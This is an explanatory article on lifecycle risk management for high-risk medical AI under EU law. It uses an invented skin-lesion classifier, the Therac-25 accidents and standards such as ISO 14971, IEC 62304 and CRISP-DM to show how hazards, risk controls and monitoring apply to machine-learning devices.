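# Managing the risks of high-risk medical AI across its lifecycle, from requirements to maintenance

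## High-risk medical AI and the language of risk management

Risk management means systematically finding out how a product could hurt people, judging how likely and how serious the injuries would be, and making them rarer or milder. Makers of medical devices have long had to do this. Many of their products now contain artificial intelligence programs that read scans, grade photographs of the eye, or warn that a patient on a ward is getting worse. These programs usually learn from data. They make some errors even when nothing is broken, and their error rate can change when the patients or the cameras change. EU law requires their makers to manage risk throughout a system's life, from the first written requirements until the last hospital stops using it.

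Two legal definitions together determine what counts as medical AI. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) covers any article, including software, that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Guidance from the EU's AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of the member states, addresses systems that fall under both laws (MDCG, 2025). Whether software is a medical device depends largely on the manufacturer's stated intention, which the MDR calls the intended purpose and which appears on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. For example, a phone app sold for sorting pictures does not become a medical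 device when a doctor uses it to photograph a mole, but it would be one if the manufacturer sold it for checking for melanoma.

### A skin-lesion tool and its yearly errors

In an invented example of such a product, a general practitioner photographs a suspicious spot on a patient's skin, and the tool returns either "refer to a dermatologist" or "no referral needed". It assesses 10,000 lesions a year, of which 200 are melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, and 9,800 are harmless. It flags 95% of the melanomas (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the harmless lesions (its specificity).

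| | Tool refers | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless lesion | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,150 | 7,850 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 95% of 200 melanomas, which is 190, and misses the other 10. It clears 80% of 9,800 harmless lesions, which is 7,840, and refers the other 1,960 unnecessarily. Because harmless lesions are far more common, only about 9% of the referred lesions are melanomas. About 1 in 785 cleared lesions is a melanoma.

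Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the tool's performance. The tool classifies 8,030 of the 10,000 lesions correctly (80.3%), but a program that labelled every lesion benign would score 98% and miss all 200 cancers.

False alarms are also easier to notice than missed cancers. Dermatologists see the needless referrals within weeks, but patients with missed melanomas are sent home, and their cancers come to light months later, perhaps at another hospital. A clinic using the tool could therefore count its false alarms fairly accurately and still not know whether it was missing 10 cancers a year or 30.

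### What "high-risk" means in EU law

In the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category rather than a description of how likely a tool is to hurt somebody or how badly, and classifying a medical device doesn't require estimating a rate of injury. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists four levels: banned practices, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. A device is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws that the Act lists, such as the MDR, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party check before sale.

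For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to check devices against EU law. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, reviews the technical documentation, and carries out inspections.

The skin-lesion tool is a product in its own right. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reserve that description for an AI system that reaches the market independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under one of the listed product laws. A safety component is part of a larger product, such as the AI inside a surgical robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, tightened the test for safety components. A component now counts if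 its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance tuning is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A module that names image files in an ultrasound scanner would presumably not count, but one that sets the power of a surgical laser would, provided the laser itself must be assessed by a notified body.

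Whether a device needs a notified body depends mostly on its MDR class. The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The MDCG maps these classes onto the AI Act as follows.

| AI device under the MDR | Notified body involved? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, ordinary | No | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
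| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Made and used within a health institution | No | No |

The MDR classifies stand-alone software in its own right, mainly under Rule 11, as the Finnish medicines agency Fimea explains. The law firm King & Spalding puts most medical AI in Class IIa or above, and another law firm, Taylor Wessing, concludes that the vast majority of AI devices are automatically high-risk. The skin-lesion tool informs a decision about cancer and is assumed here to be high-risk as well.

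The AI Act does not change a device's MDR class, so a Class IIa device stays in Class IIa after it becomes a high-risk AI system. The same software can therefore be in the second-lowest of four MDR classes and in the highest risk level that the AI Act permits. This mismatch is deliberate. *Recital 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that it arises because the MDR requires third-party assessment for medium-risk products as well as high-risk ones.

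The last row of the table shows how much the legal category can differ from the everyday meaning of "high-risk". Suppose a university hospital builds an identical tool for its own patients. The MDR exempts such in-house devices from most of its requirements, on several conditions. For instance, the hospital may not transfer the tool to another legal entity and must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. No notified body examines the tool, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even though it still misses 10 melanomas out of 200. The hospital must still run a risk management system, because that duty is among the MDR's general safety requirements, and the exemption leaves the relevant parts of those requirements in force.

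Article 6 has a separate route for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the provider of a system on that list may argue that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That exception does not apply to the product route, so the maker of the skin-lesion tool could not leave the high-risk category by citing excellent test results.

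The duties for high-risk AI, including risk management under Article 9, apply to devices from 2 August 2028, but they may change before then. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and give the AI Act only a limited role. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the wider reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

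The two laws also use different names for the parties involved. The company that makes the skin-lesion tool is the manufacturer under the MDR and the provider under the AI Act. The practice or hospital that uses the tool is the deployer under the AI Act. The doctor who operates it is a user under the MDR, and MDCG warns against treating "user" and "deployer" as the same thing.

### From a wrong answer to an injured patient

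In one of the ten missed melanomas, a doctor photographs a dark spot on a patient's calf, and the tool's output is that no referral is needed. In risk management, this wrong output is a hazard, a potential source of harm. It has not harmed anyone yet, and it never would have if the photograph had been a test image on a developer's laptop.

The doctor then accepts the answer and sends the patient home. The error now affects the patient's care, which makes this a hazardous situation, meaning circumstances that expose someone to the hazard. The tumour grows over the next months, and by the time it is diagnosed, treatment is more intensive and the chance of a cure is lower. The harm is the damage this delay does to the patient's health.

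These meanings follow ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices. The MDR defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it uses the word "hazard" without defining it.

A wrong output from a tool that assesses moles does not always harm the patient. A doctor may refer a suspicious mole even if the tool rates it benign, or a patient who is sent home may notice the mole changing and return within three weeks, before the delay does damage. To estimate the risk, the manufacturer needs to know separately how often the tool errs, how often clinicians act on the error, and how often the resulting delay causes harm. Tests on stored photographs measure only how often the tool errs.

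In a needless referral, the false alarm is the hazard, the hazardous situation arises when a patient with a harmless mole undergoes a biopsy, and the harm might be an infected wound. The Commission's draft guidelines list both false positives and false negatives among the failures that can endanger health. They count injury, impairment and serious psychological trauma as harm to health, and they exclude inconvenience without a safety hazard from "endangerment". Under the guidelines, two weeks of ordinary worry probably does not qualify, though patients may disagree.

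Under the AI Act, risk management has to cover fundamental rights and bias in the data as well as harm to health, as Fimea notes. If most of the ten melanomas missed each year were on dark skin, the total would be the same, but the manufacturer would also have to deal with discrimination.

A risk control is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. The MDR ranks controls in a fixed order, with safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and user training. For the skin-lesion tool, that could mean better training images, then an alert when a photograph is too blurred to judge, then a warning in the instructions about body sites where the tool performs badly.

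Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. The manufacturer must judge it acceptable for each hazard and for the device as a whole, and must inform users about it. It need not be zero. The MDR asks for risks to be as low as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". This qualification is needed because a tool that referred all 10,000 patients in the example would miss no melanomas, but would send 9,800 people to a dermatologist unnecessarily. It would also have no benefit, since the practice could refer everyone without it.

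### Why the work goes round in a loop

Risk management applies these ideas in four steps. The manufacturer identifies the hazards and the situations in which they could reach a patient. It evaluates each risk by estimating the probability and severity of the harm and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It reduces the unacceptable risks. Then it re-evaluates the risks to check whether the controls work and how much risk remains, and starts again if the result is unsatisfactory. The risk management file links each hazard to its evaluation, its controls and the proof that they work. The MDR describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process throughout the entire lifecycle of a device", so the manufacturer repeats these steps in every lifecycle phase. A phase is a stage with its own tasks and outputs, such as data collection, testing or maintenance.

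Risk management has to be repeated partly because the team learns some facts late. While writing requirements, the team can only hope for 95% sensitivity. Data collection may reveal that the archive contains hardly any photographs of dark skin, and testing then measures the tool's sensitivity. The risk can also change after release. Suppose a specialist clinic adopts the tool, and 1,000 of the 10,000 lesions it sees each year are melanomas. The same software, with the same sensitivity, now misses 50 cancers a year instead of 10. The MDR therefore requires manufacturers to reassess their risk estimates using what they learn from devices in use, and to amend the controls if necessary.

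The other reason is that a control can create a new risk. Suppose the manufacturer makes the tool more cautious, which raises sensitivity to 98% and lowers specificity to 70%. Missed melanomas fall from 10 to 4, while needless referrals rise from 1,960 to 2,940. If the dermatology clinic has a fixed number of appointments, those 980 extra patients lengthen the wait for the 196 people referred with melanoma, which offsets some of the delay the change prevented.

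A human check has risks too. A practice might ask a nurse to look again at every lesion that the tool clears. The nurse would see one melanoma in about 785 photographs, and few people stay alert when melanomas are that rare. Doctors may also examine the skin less carefully because they know the nurse will check. The second look may still be worth having, but it needs its own entry in the risk management file that lists its hazards and the evidence that it works.

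## Medical software gets a risk process, 1985 to 2019

Software engineers had models of the lifecycle well before medical device makers had a standard for risk. In the waterfall model, a team works through requirements, design, coding, testing and maintenance in order, and each phase starts from the document or program produced by the one before. Winston Royce, an American engineer, drew this sequence in a 1970 paper. He pointed out that its main weakness is that timing problems appear only when the whole program runs, near the end, when fixing them may mean redesigning it.

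The V-model keeps the same phases but pairs each early one with a later test. Engineers draw it as a V, with the planning phases down the left side, the code at the bottom and the tests up the right.

| Phase | What it hands to the next phase | Test that later checks it |
|---|---|---|
| User needs | A statement of what clinicians and patients need | Validation with users |
| Software requirements | A numbered list of what the software must do | System test |
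| Architecture | A division into parts that exchange data | Integration test |
| Detailed design and coding | Small units of working code | Unit test |

*Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) describes much the same sequence in medical software today. A system test compares the software with its written requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. The system test can miss a mistake in the requirements because testers work from the same document as the programmers.

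### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the effects. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it used a beam with about 100 times the current, which struck a target and produced X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the strong beam would reach a patient while the turntable was in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL chose not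 to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that she needed "e" for electrons, corrected the entry and started the treatment. She made the correction within the eight seconds or so that the software took to set the machine's magnets. Because of a programming error, the software registered corrections only at the start of this period. The turntable moved to the electron position while other settings stayed at their X-ray values. The screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed. Leveson and Turner report that the dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, based on later simulations, against a prescription of 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the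 accident, the same kind of quick correction led to a fatal overdose in a second patient.

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error. While the operator set up the machine, one routine ran hundreds of times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. Any value except zero triggered a check of the turntable. The counter was one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at one of those moments. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

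AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL tested mostly on the complete machine, and such tests could easily miss both errors. If each "set" command were equally likely to fall on any pass, a tester who gave it 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of missing the Yakima fault. A unit test that ran the routine 256 times and checked the counter would have found it every time.

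The Tyler fault was harder to catch because it appeared only when several tasks ran together and the operator typed quickly. AECL's engineers spent a day on the Tyler machine without reproducing the fault. The hospital's physicist reproduced it after the second accident, but he had to practise the keystrokes first. According to Leveson and Turner, Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that testing was unlikely to find every such error, so designers also had to prevent errors from having catastrophic results.

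The Therac-20 shows how much the missing hardware mattered. It had the same editing error, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, the error merely blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine.

Coding was only one of the phases that went wrong. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the assumption that testing had reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification. The design made software a single point of failure. Leveson and Turner add that most computer-related accidents up to then had come from faulty or incomplete requirements rather than coding errors.

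AECL also handled the early warnings badly. After the first accident, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL blamed a switch failure that it could not reproduce, modified the switch and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". That December, a year before the last accident, a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns. The hospital's staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because of AECL's claim.

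Some of this history is uncertain. Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information on AECL's development and quality control, and inferred much of it from letters and testimony. They could link specific coding errors to only three of the six accidents. AECL's final repair plan, in July 1987, corrected the known errors but did not depend on finding every one, because it also added independent hardware, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

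### From EN 1441 to ISO 14971

AECL had analysed risks before the accidents, but it had no working procedure for using complaints to update the analysis. EN 1441, the first European standard on the subject, also covered only risk analysis, which EU directives had made compulsory for medical devices. It gave manufacturers a method for identifying hazards and estimating risks. According to *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), it did not cover controlling those risks or following them up after sale.

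In 1998 an international working group turned EN 1441 into ISO 14971-1, with few changes. The group meant it to be the first part of a series, but then decided to put the whole process into one document. That document became the first edition of ISO 14971 in 2000 and included monitoring after production. A second edition followed in 2007 and a third in December 2019.

The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), gives more attention to benefits and more detail on what manufacturers must do after sale. It also makes explicit that the process covers data and system security. ISO confirmed this edition in March 2025, and it remains current. A planned guide to applying it to machine learning will leave the process unchanged, according to *Medical devices*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

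### The steps of ISO 14971

The first step is a plan that turns top management's policy on acceptable risk into criteria for the particular device. ISO 14971 requires such criteria but doesn't set the acceptable levels. The maker of the skin-lesion tool would have to decide how many missed melanomas it could accept, taking account of the law, relevant standards and what comparable products achieve. It is better to set the criteria before testing, because a team that has just measured 95% sensitivity has a motive to find 95% acceptable.

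In the risk analysis, the manufacturer describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a patient borrowing the tool to check a mole at home. It then identifies hazards and hazardous situations and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Risk evaluation compares these estimates with the criteria in the plan. Many manufacturers use a chart of probability against severity, sometimes with a scoring formula. Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart alone cannot serve as the criteria, because regulations and technical standards may require more.

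To control risk, the manufacturer compares possible measures, implements the ones it chooses, and verifies that they are in place and that they work. It evaluates the residual risk, weighing it against the benefits where necessary, and checks whether the measures have created new risks.

Next, the manufacturer judges the overall residual risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose the ten melanomas that the skin-lesion tool misses each year have ten different causes, such as blur, hair or a tattoo. Each miss might look tolerable by itself, but the manufacturer must also decide whether all ten together are acceptable. The 2019 edition requires the plan to include a method and criteria for this judgement, and the criteria can differ from those for single risks.

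Before selling the device, the manufacturer checks whether it has carried out the plan and records the results in a risk management report. The last step, production and post-production activities, lasts as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer collects information, decides whether it is relevant to safety, and acts on it if so. This step would have required AECL to review its risk analysis after the Georgia physicist's question.

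### Two probabilities in every harm

An annex to ISO 14971 divides the probability of harm into two factors, as Outsourced Pharma (2021) explains. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

The skin-lesion tool checks 10,000 lesions a year and wrongly clears 10 melanomas. If doctors refer two of those patients anyway and send the other eight home, P1 is 8 in 10,000, or 0.0008. If the delay in diagnosis harms a quarter of the eight, P2 is 0.25. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives a probability of harm of 0.0002 per lesion, or two harmed patients a year.

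The split shows which probability a risk control would lower. A more sensitive model lowers P1. Booking every cleared patient for another check in six weeks leaves P1 unchanged but lowers P2, because it shortens the delay.

Some practitioners don't find the formula useful. In *Probability of Occurrence*, a discussion on a professional forum (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary called it "pedagogical and not practical" and pointed out that the annex creates no requirements. For the skin-lesion tool, though, the two numbers would come from different evidence, P1 from a study of doctors using the tool and P2 from data on delayed melanoma diagnoses.

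### IEC 62304 and the software lifecycle

ISO 14971 applies to devices of every kind, so it doesn't describe how to develop software. In 2006 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a standard that does, IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, and amended it in 2015. It covers software that is itself a medical device and software inside a larger device. It doesn't cover validation or final release of the device.

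ITU's *AI software life cycle specification* (2023), from the UN's telecommunications agency, explains that the exclusion arose because the standard's drafters had embedded software in mind, such as the code inside a scanner. They assumed that other standards would cover the whole product, including user needs and validation. A product like the skin-lesion tool has no surrounding machine, so IEC 82304-1 added those steps for stand-alone health software in 2016.

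Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer plans the development, defines the requirements, designs the architecture and then the details, and codes the units. It then tests the units, combines them, tests the combination, tests the whole software system and releases it. These are the phases of the V-model, but ITU notes that a team can also repeat them, a few features at a time.

Four other processes accompany development:

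- Maintenance covers changes after release. The manufacturer must analyse each change and repeat the development activities that it affects.
- Risk management links the software to the ISO 14971 file.
- Configuration management keeps track of which version of each component is in each release.
- Problem resolution takes a reported fault through investigation, a decision, a correction and a new test.

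AECL was weak in several of these areas. Until the FDA objected, it had not planned to check that copies of its corrected software were exact, or to repeat its new test procedure after later changes.

The amount of work depends on the software's safety class. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide*, the classes reflect the harm a failure could cause, and higher classes bring stricter controls.

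| Class | Worst harm from a software failure | Examples of what the manufacturer must produce |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Requirements and system tests |
| B | Injury, but not serious | Also an architecture and unit tests |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit |

These classes are separate from the MDR classes. A missed melanoma can be fatal, so the skin-lesion tool would start in Class C. Since 2015, manufacturers have been able to assign a lower class if measures outside the software reduce the risk enough. The maker might cite the doctor's examination of the mole as such a measure, but that would be a weak argument if doctors use the tool because they find melanomas hard to recognise.

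### How a risk control becomes code

Suppose the risk analysis finds that the skin-lesion tool misses some melanomas because the photographs are blurred, and the manufacturer decides that the tool should reject blurred photographs. Somebody then has to turn this risk control into a precise requirement so that programmers can build it and testers can check it.

| Record | Invented entry for the skin-lesion tool |
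|---|---|
| Hazard | "No referral needed" for a melanoma in a blurred photograph |
| Risk control | Reject blurred photographs |
| Requirement 41 | If the sharpness score is below 0.60, show "retake photograph" and give no referral advice |
| Architecture | A sharpness module that runs before the melanoma model |
| Unit test | The module rejects a score of 0.59 and accepts 0.60 |
| Integration test | A rejected photograph never reaches the melanoma model |
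| System test | The complete tool shows the message and gives no advice |

Each entry refers to the one before it, which engineers call traceability. If a programmer later wants to lower the threshold to 0.50 because doctors complain about retakes, the programmer can follow the references back to the missed melanomas that the threshold is meant to prevent. Without the references, the change might look like a harmless convenience. AECL made a similar change when operators complained about slow data entry. It let them copy treatment data with the return key, and that shortcut later contributed to several of the accidents.

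Passing all three tests proves only that the control is in place. To show that it works, the manufacturer also needs evidence that the tool misses fewer melanomas when it rejects photographs below 0.60. The control may also create a new risk, since a doctor who has to retake a picture four times may give up and rely on a quick glance.

### Why nobody knows how often software will fail

An engineer can estimate how often a resistor fails by running a thousand of them until some burn out. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same errors. Whether an error causes a failure depends on the inputs and the timing, so how often the software fails depends on how people use the device. The Tyler machine treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there. A failure rate calculated from those patients would have been zero, and would not have accounted for operators typing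 faster as they gained experience.

IEC 62304 avoids the estimate by requiring manufacturers to assume, when they assign a safety class, that the probability of software failure is 1. The class then depends on the consequences, including how severe the harm could be and whether anything outside the software would prevent it. For the blur control, the manufacturer would assume that the sharpness module lets every blurred photograph through, and then consider what would happen to the patients.

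AECL used both approaches when it reanalysed the Therac-25 after the accidents. In one part of the analysis, its engineers treated any combination of software faults as a single event and did not assume that other software would limit the effects. Leveson and Turner considered this reasonable and conservative. In another part, the engineers applied one generic failure rate to every software event, which Leveson and Turner compared to assigning the same rate to every possible failure of a car.

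Assuming that software will fail also has a drawback. A carefully tested program and a carelessly tested one get the same class if their failures could do the same harm, so the class can't be used to tell which is more reliable.

### Behaviour that people specify and write

IEC 62304 is under revision. A draft second edition went to a vote in early 2021, according to IEC's *Health software -- Software life cycle processes* (2021), but never became a standard. The project page for the current attempt, IEC's *Health software*, listed a committee draft for May 2026. The proposed text would replace the three classes with two levels and cover all health software. IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 working draft puts guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

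ISO 14971 and the published IEC 62304 come from a time when people specified what medical software should do and programmers wrote the instructions. Software failed when it departed from the specification, and an engineer could trace the failure to a line of code, as AECL eventually did with its one-byte counter. The sharpness module in the skin-lesion tool still fits this pattern.

The risk process doesn't fit the melanoma model as well. Nobody can write down rules that separate every melanoma from every harmless mole, so the developers train the model on labelled photographs and specify a success rate instead. If the requirement is 95% sensitivity, a model that misses 10 of 200 melanomas has met it. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and Granlund and colleagues point out that AI can introduce risks that are not apparent in the code. The developers could retrain the model on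 more photographs so that it catches those ten, but it might then miss others it used to catch.

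## CRISP-DM and the lifecycle models for machine learning, from 1999

While a working group was turning EN 1441 into ISO 14971, a few companies were writing the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM). Data mining means searching large collections of records for useful patterns, such as the habits of customers who are about to leave a bank. CRISP-DM covers much of the work behind a model like the one in the skin-lesion tool, but the companies wrote it with business projects in mind rather than patients.

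*CRISP-DM 1.0*, the official guide by Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000), dates the idea to late 1996 and names three founders: the carmaker Daimler-Benz, the software firm ISL (later part of SPSS) and the computer company NCR. Colin Shearer of SPSS, in the *Journal of Data Warehousing* (2000), adds a fourth, the Dutch insurer OHRA. The founders had worked out their methods as they went along, and they wanted to show customers that data mining was mature enough to rely on. The European Commission helped pay for the project. The group tried the process at Mercedes-Benz and OHRA, had a good draft by mid-1999, and published version 1.0 in August 2000.

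The guide divides a project into six phases and each phase into tasks, and it specifies what each task should produce, usually a report. The tasks are deliberately general. For example, "clean data" is the same task for an insurer and a carmaker, and each project team works out the details.

### The six phases, applied to the skin-lesion tool

In the first phase, business understanding, the team finds out what the customer wants and translates it into a technical goal. For the skin-lesion tool, the business objective might be to diagnose melanomas earlier without sending dermatologists too many referrals. The technical goal would be a model with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The team also lists its resources, assumptions, constraints, risks, costs and benefits, and writes a project plan. Chapman and colleagues warn that a team that neglects this phase may produce "the right answers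 to the wrong questions". For example, it might build a model that works only on dermatologists' close-up photographs when general practitioners are going to use their phones.

In the data understanding phase, the team collects initial data, describes it, explores it and checks its quality, and writes a report on each task. One of the guide's questions is whether the data cover all the cases required. If a hospital archive supplies 40,000 photographs and only 400 show dark skin, the data don't, so the team returns to business understanding and either looks for more photographs or narrows the tool's purpose.

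Data preparation produces the dataset for the model. The team selects records, cleans them, derives new values from old ones, merges sources and puts everything in one format. It must record why it included some data and left out the rest. For example, it might keep only photographs with a biopsy result, because those labels are reliable. But doctors rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless, so this choice would remove most of the ordinary moles that the tool will assess in general practice.

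Shearer reports that data preparation usually takes 50 to 70% of the time and effort, and data understanding another 20 to 30%. Modelling, evaluation and business understanding take 10 to 20% each, and planning the deployment takes 5 to 10%. These figures can only be rough, since even the low ends of the ranges add up to 105%.

In the modelling phase, the team chooses a technique, designs a test, builds one or more models and compares them. The team usually has to set some of the photographs aside for the test before training. If one patient's moles appear in both the training data and the test, the model may score well partly because it was trained on photographs of that patient's skin. Some techniques need data in a particular form, so the team often has to go back to data preparation.

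In evaluation, the team checks whether the model serves the business objective as well as the technical goal. The skin-lesion model might reach 95% sensitivity and still be useless if doctors referred nearly every patient it cleared. The team also reviews its own work, checking, for instance, that the model uses only information that will be available when it is in use. The archive might record which clinic took each photograph, and a model could learn that pictures from the melanoma clinic usually show melanomas. A general practitioner's photograph would not come with that information. The team then decides whether to deploy the model, go back for another round or start a new project.

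Deployment can mean anything from handing over a report to building the model into daily operations. The team plans the release, monitoring and maintenance, then writes a final report and notes what it has learned. A circle surrounds all six phases in the guide's diagram because a finished project tends to raise questions for the next one.

### Risks to the project, not to the patient

CRISP-DM has a task for listing risks, which it defines as events that could delay the project or make it fail. Chapman and colleagues give examples such as a competitor getting better results first, a department running out of funding, and data of poor quality or coverage. The team writes a contingency plan for each risk. For the skin-lesion tool, the shortage of dark-skin photographs would belong on this list as a threat to the schedule or the result. The guide does not tell the team to consider who would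 be hurt if it went ahead despite the shortage.

In many of the projects the founders had in mind, a wrong prediction cost little more than a wasted letter to a customer. But Shearer's article for the Data Warehousing Institute also describes credit scoring, in which a bank uses a model to accept or reject applicants and a wrong prediction can do more harm. The risk he mentions is that the bank will lend to someone who won't repay. A reliable applicant whom the model wrongly rejects also suffers, but the process has no step for considering people who are neither the analyst nor the analyst's customer.

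The guide does require success criteria, such as a 10% better response to a mailing campaign, but these differ from the criteria for acceptable risk in ISO 14971. Suppose the skin-lesion project counted as a success if it cut needless referrals from 1,960 to 1,500. The developers could achieve that by raising the model's threshold for referral, but missed melanomas might rise from 10 to 20. The project would still meet its success criterion, and CRISP-DM would not require the developers to set a limit on missed melanomas.

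The CRISP-DM guide covers maintenance in more detail than one might expect for 2000. The team has to consider what could change in the model's surroundings, decide how to monitor its accuracy, and define when to stop using it, such as when accuracy falls below a threshold. But this task only produces a plan, and CRISP-DM has no phase after deployment in which somebody monitors the model, re-evaluates it and decides whether it is still good enough.

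### What Microsoft and a Dutch bank added

By the late 2010s, software companies were building models into products that ran for years. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, describe how teams at Microsoft did this. They interviewed 14 people, mostly senior, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI, of whom 551 (about 13%) replied.

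Their workflow has nine stages: model requirements, data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Feature engineering means choosing or computing the properties the model will use, such as a mole's diameter, although image models often learn these for themselves. Monitoring is now a separate stage, and the team can return from it to any earlier stage to fix a problem. For example, if a clinic's patients differ from those in the training photographs, the team may have to collect new data and repeat the stages that follow.

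Amershi and colleagues also identify three ways in which machine learning differs from other software. Data is harder to find, manage and version than code. Adapting a model to a new use takes skills that software teams often lack. Models are also hard to keep separate from one another, so improving one can make the whole system worse.

Suppose the skin-lesion tool uses one model to find the mole and crop the photograph, and another to judge the crop. The developers improve the first model so that it crops more tightly. The second model learned from looser crops, which showed some of the surrounding skin, and it may now miss more melanomas. A unit test of the cropping model would show an improvement, and only a test of the whole tool on enough melanomas would reveal the loss.

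Microsoft had years of experience with machine learning, so its teams may not have had the same problems as a company new to it. Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, studied the bank ING, which was still adopting machine learning. They interviewed 17 people, including data scientists, engineers and two model risk advisers, for about an hour each, and stopped when three people in a row had added nothing new. They sorted their notes into themes and compared them with the bank's internal documents.

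Haakman and colleagues concluded that existing lifecycle models had overlooked data collection, feasibility studies, documentation, monitoring and model risk assessment. For data collection and monitoring, this is partly a matter of emphasis, since CRISP-DM includes data collection as a task and Microsoft's nine-stage workflow has stages for both. Model risk assessment was missing from all three models they examined, which were CRISP-DM, the nine-stage workflow and another Microsoft process.

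At ING, a specialised team independent of the developers helped assess each model. The team determined whether something counted as a model, what it included, what type it was and how closely to review it, then examined the sources of risk. Banks had long assessed financial models this way, but the risk specialists did not at first know enough about machine learning to judge the new models with confidence.

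The assessment also took a lot of work. One IT manager told the interviewers that people spent 70% of their time writing documents to show that their code complied with the rules. Every version needed new documentation and a manual audit, which made continuous retraining difficult. Haakman and colleagues suspect that healthcare technology has a similar problem, since its risk experts also need to understand both regulation and AI.

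The study covers one bank, ING, and relies on what employees said about their own work. When its authors sent the results to 19 people there, one read them thoroughly. That reader agreed with the findings but pointed out that the bank had no standard method yet. ING's risk assessment is also about complying with regulations, ethics and the bank's own values, so it can't simply replace an analysis of injuries to patients.

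### CRISP-ML(Q) puts a risk step into every task

Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) adapted CRISP-DM for machine learning in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, where the Q stands for quality assurance. Several of them worked at Mercedes-Benz, where the founders of CRISP-DM had tested the original model. The team merged the business understanding and data understanding phases, because the available data often determine what a project can aim for, and added a sixth phase for monitoring and maintenance.

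In each task, the team states the requirements and constraints, then identifies what could go wrong. If a risk is too great, the team chooses a method to reduce it and checks again.

| Phase | Example of a risk | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Business and data understanding | Too few samples for the model to work on new cases | Add expert knowledge, improve the data, or stop the project |
| Data preparation | A noise filter removes useful information | Document the filter and evaluate its effect |
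| Modelling | A good result comes from a lucky training run | Repeat the training with different random starting values and report the average and the spread |
| Evaluation | Information from the test data leaks into training | Hold back a separate test set, ideally collected by another team |
| Deployment | Errors appear that no test revealed | Release gradually and keep an earlier version ready |
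| Monitoring and maintenance | Incoming data no longer resemble the training data | Compare the two, retrain if necessary, and evaluate again before release |

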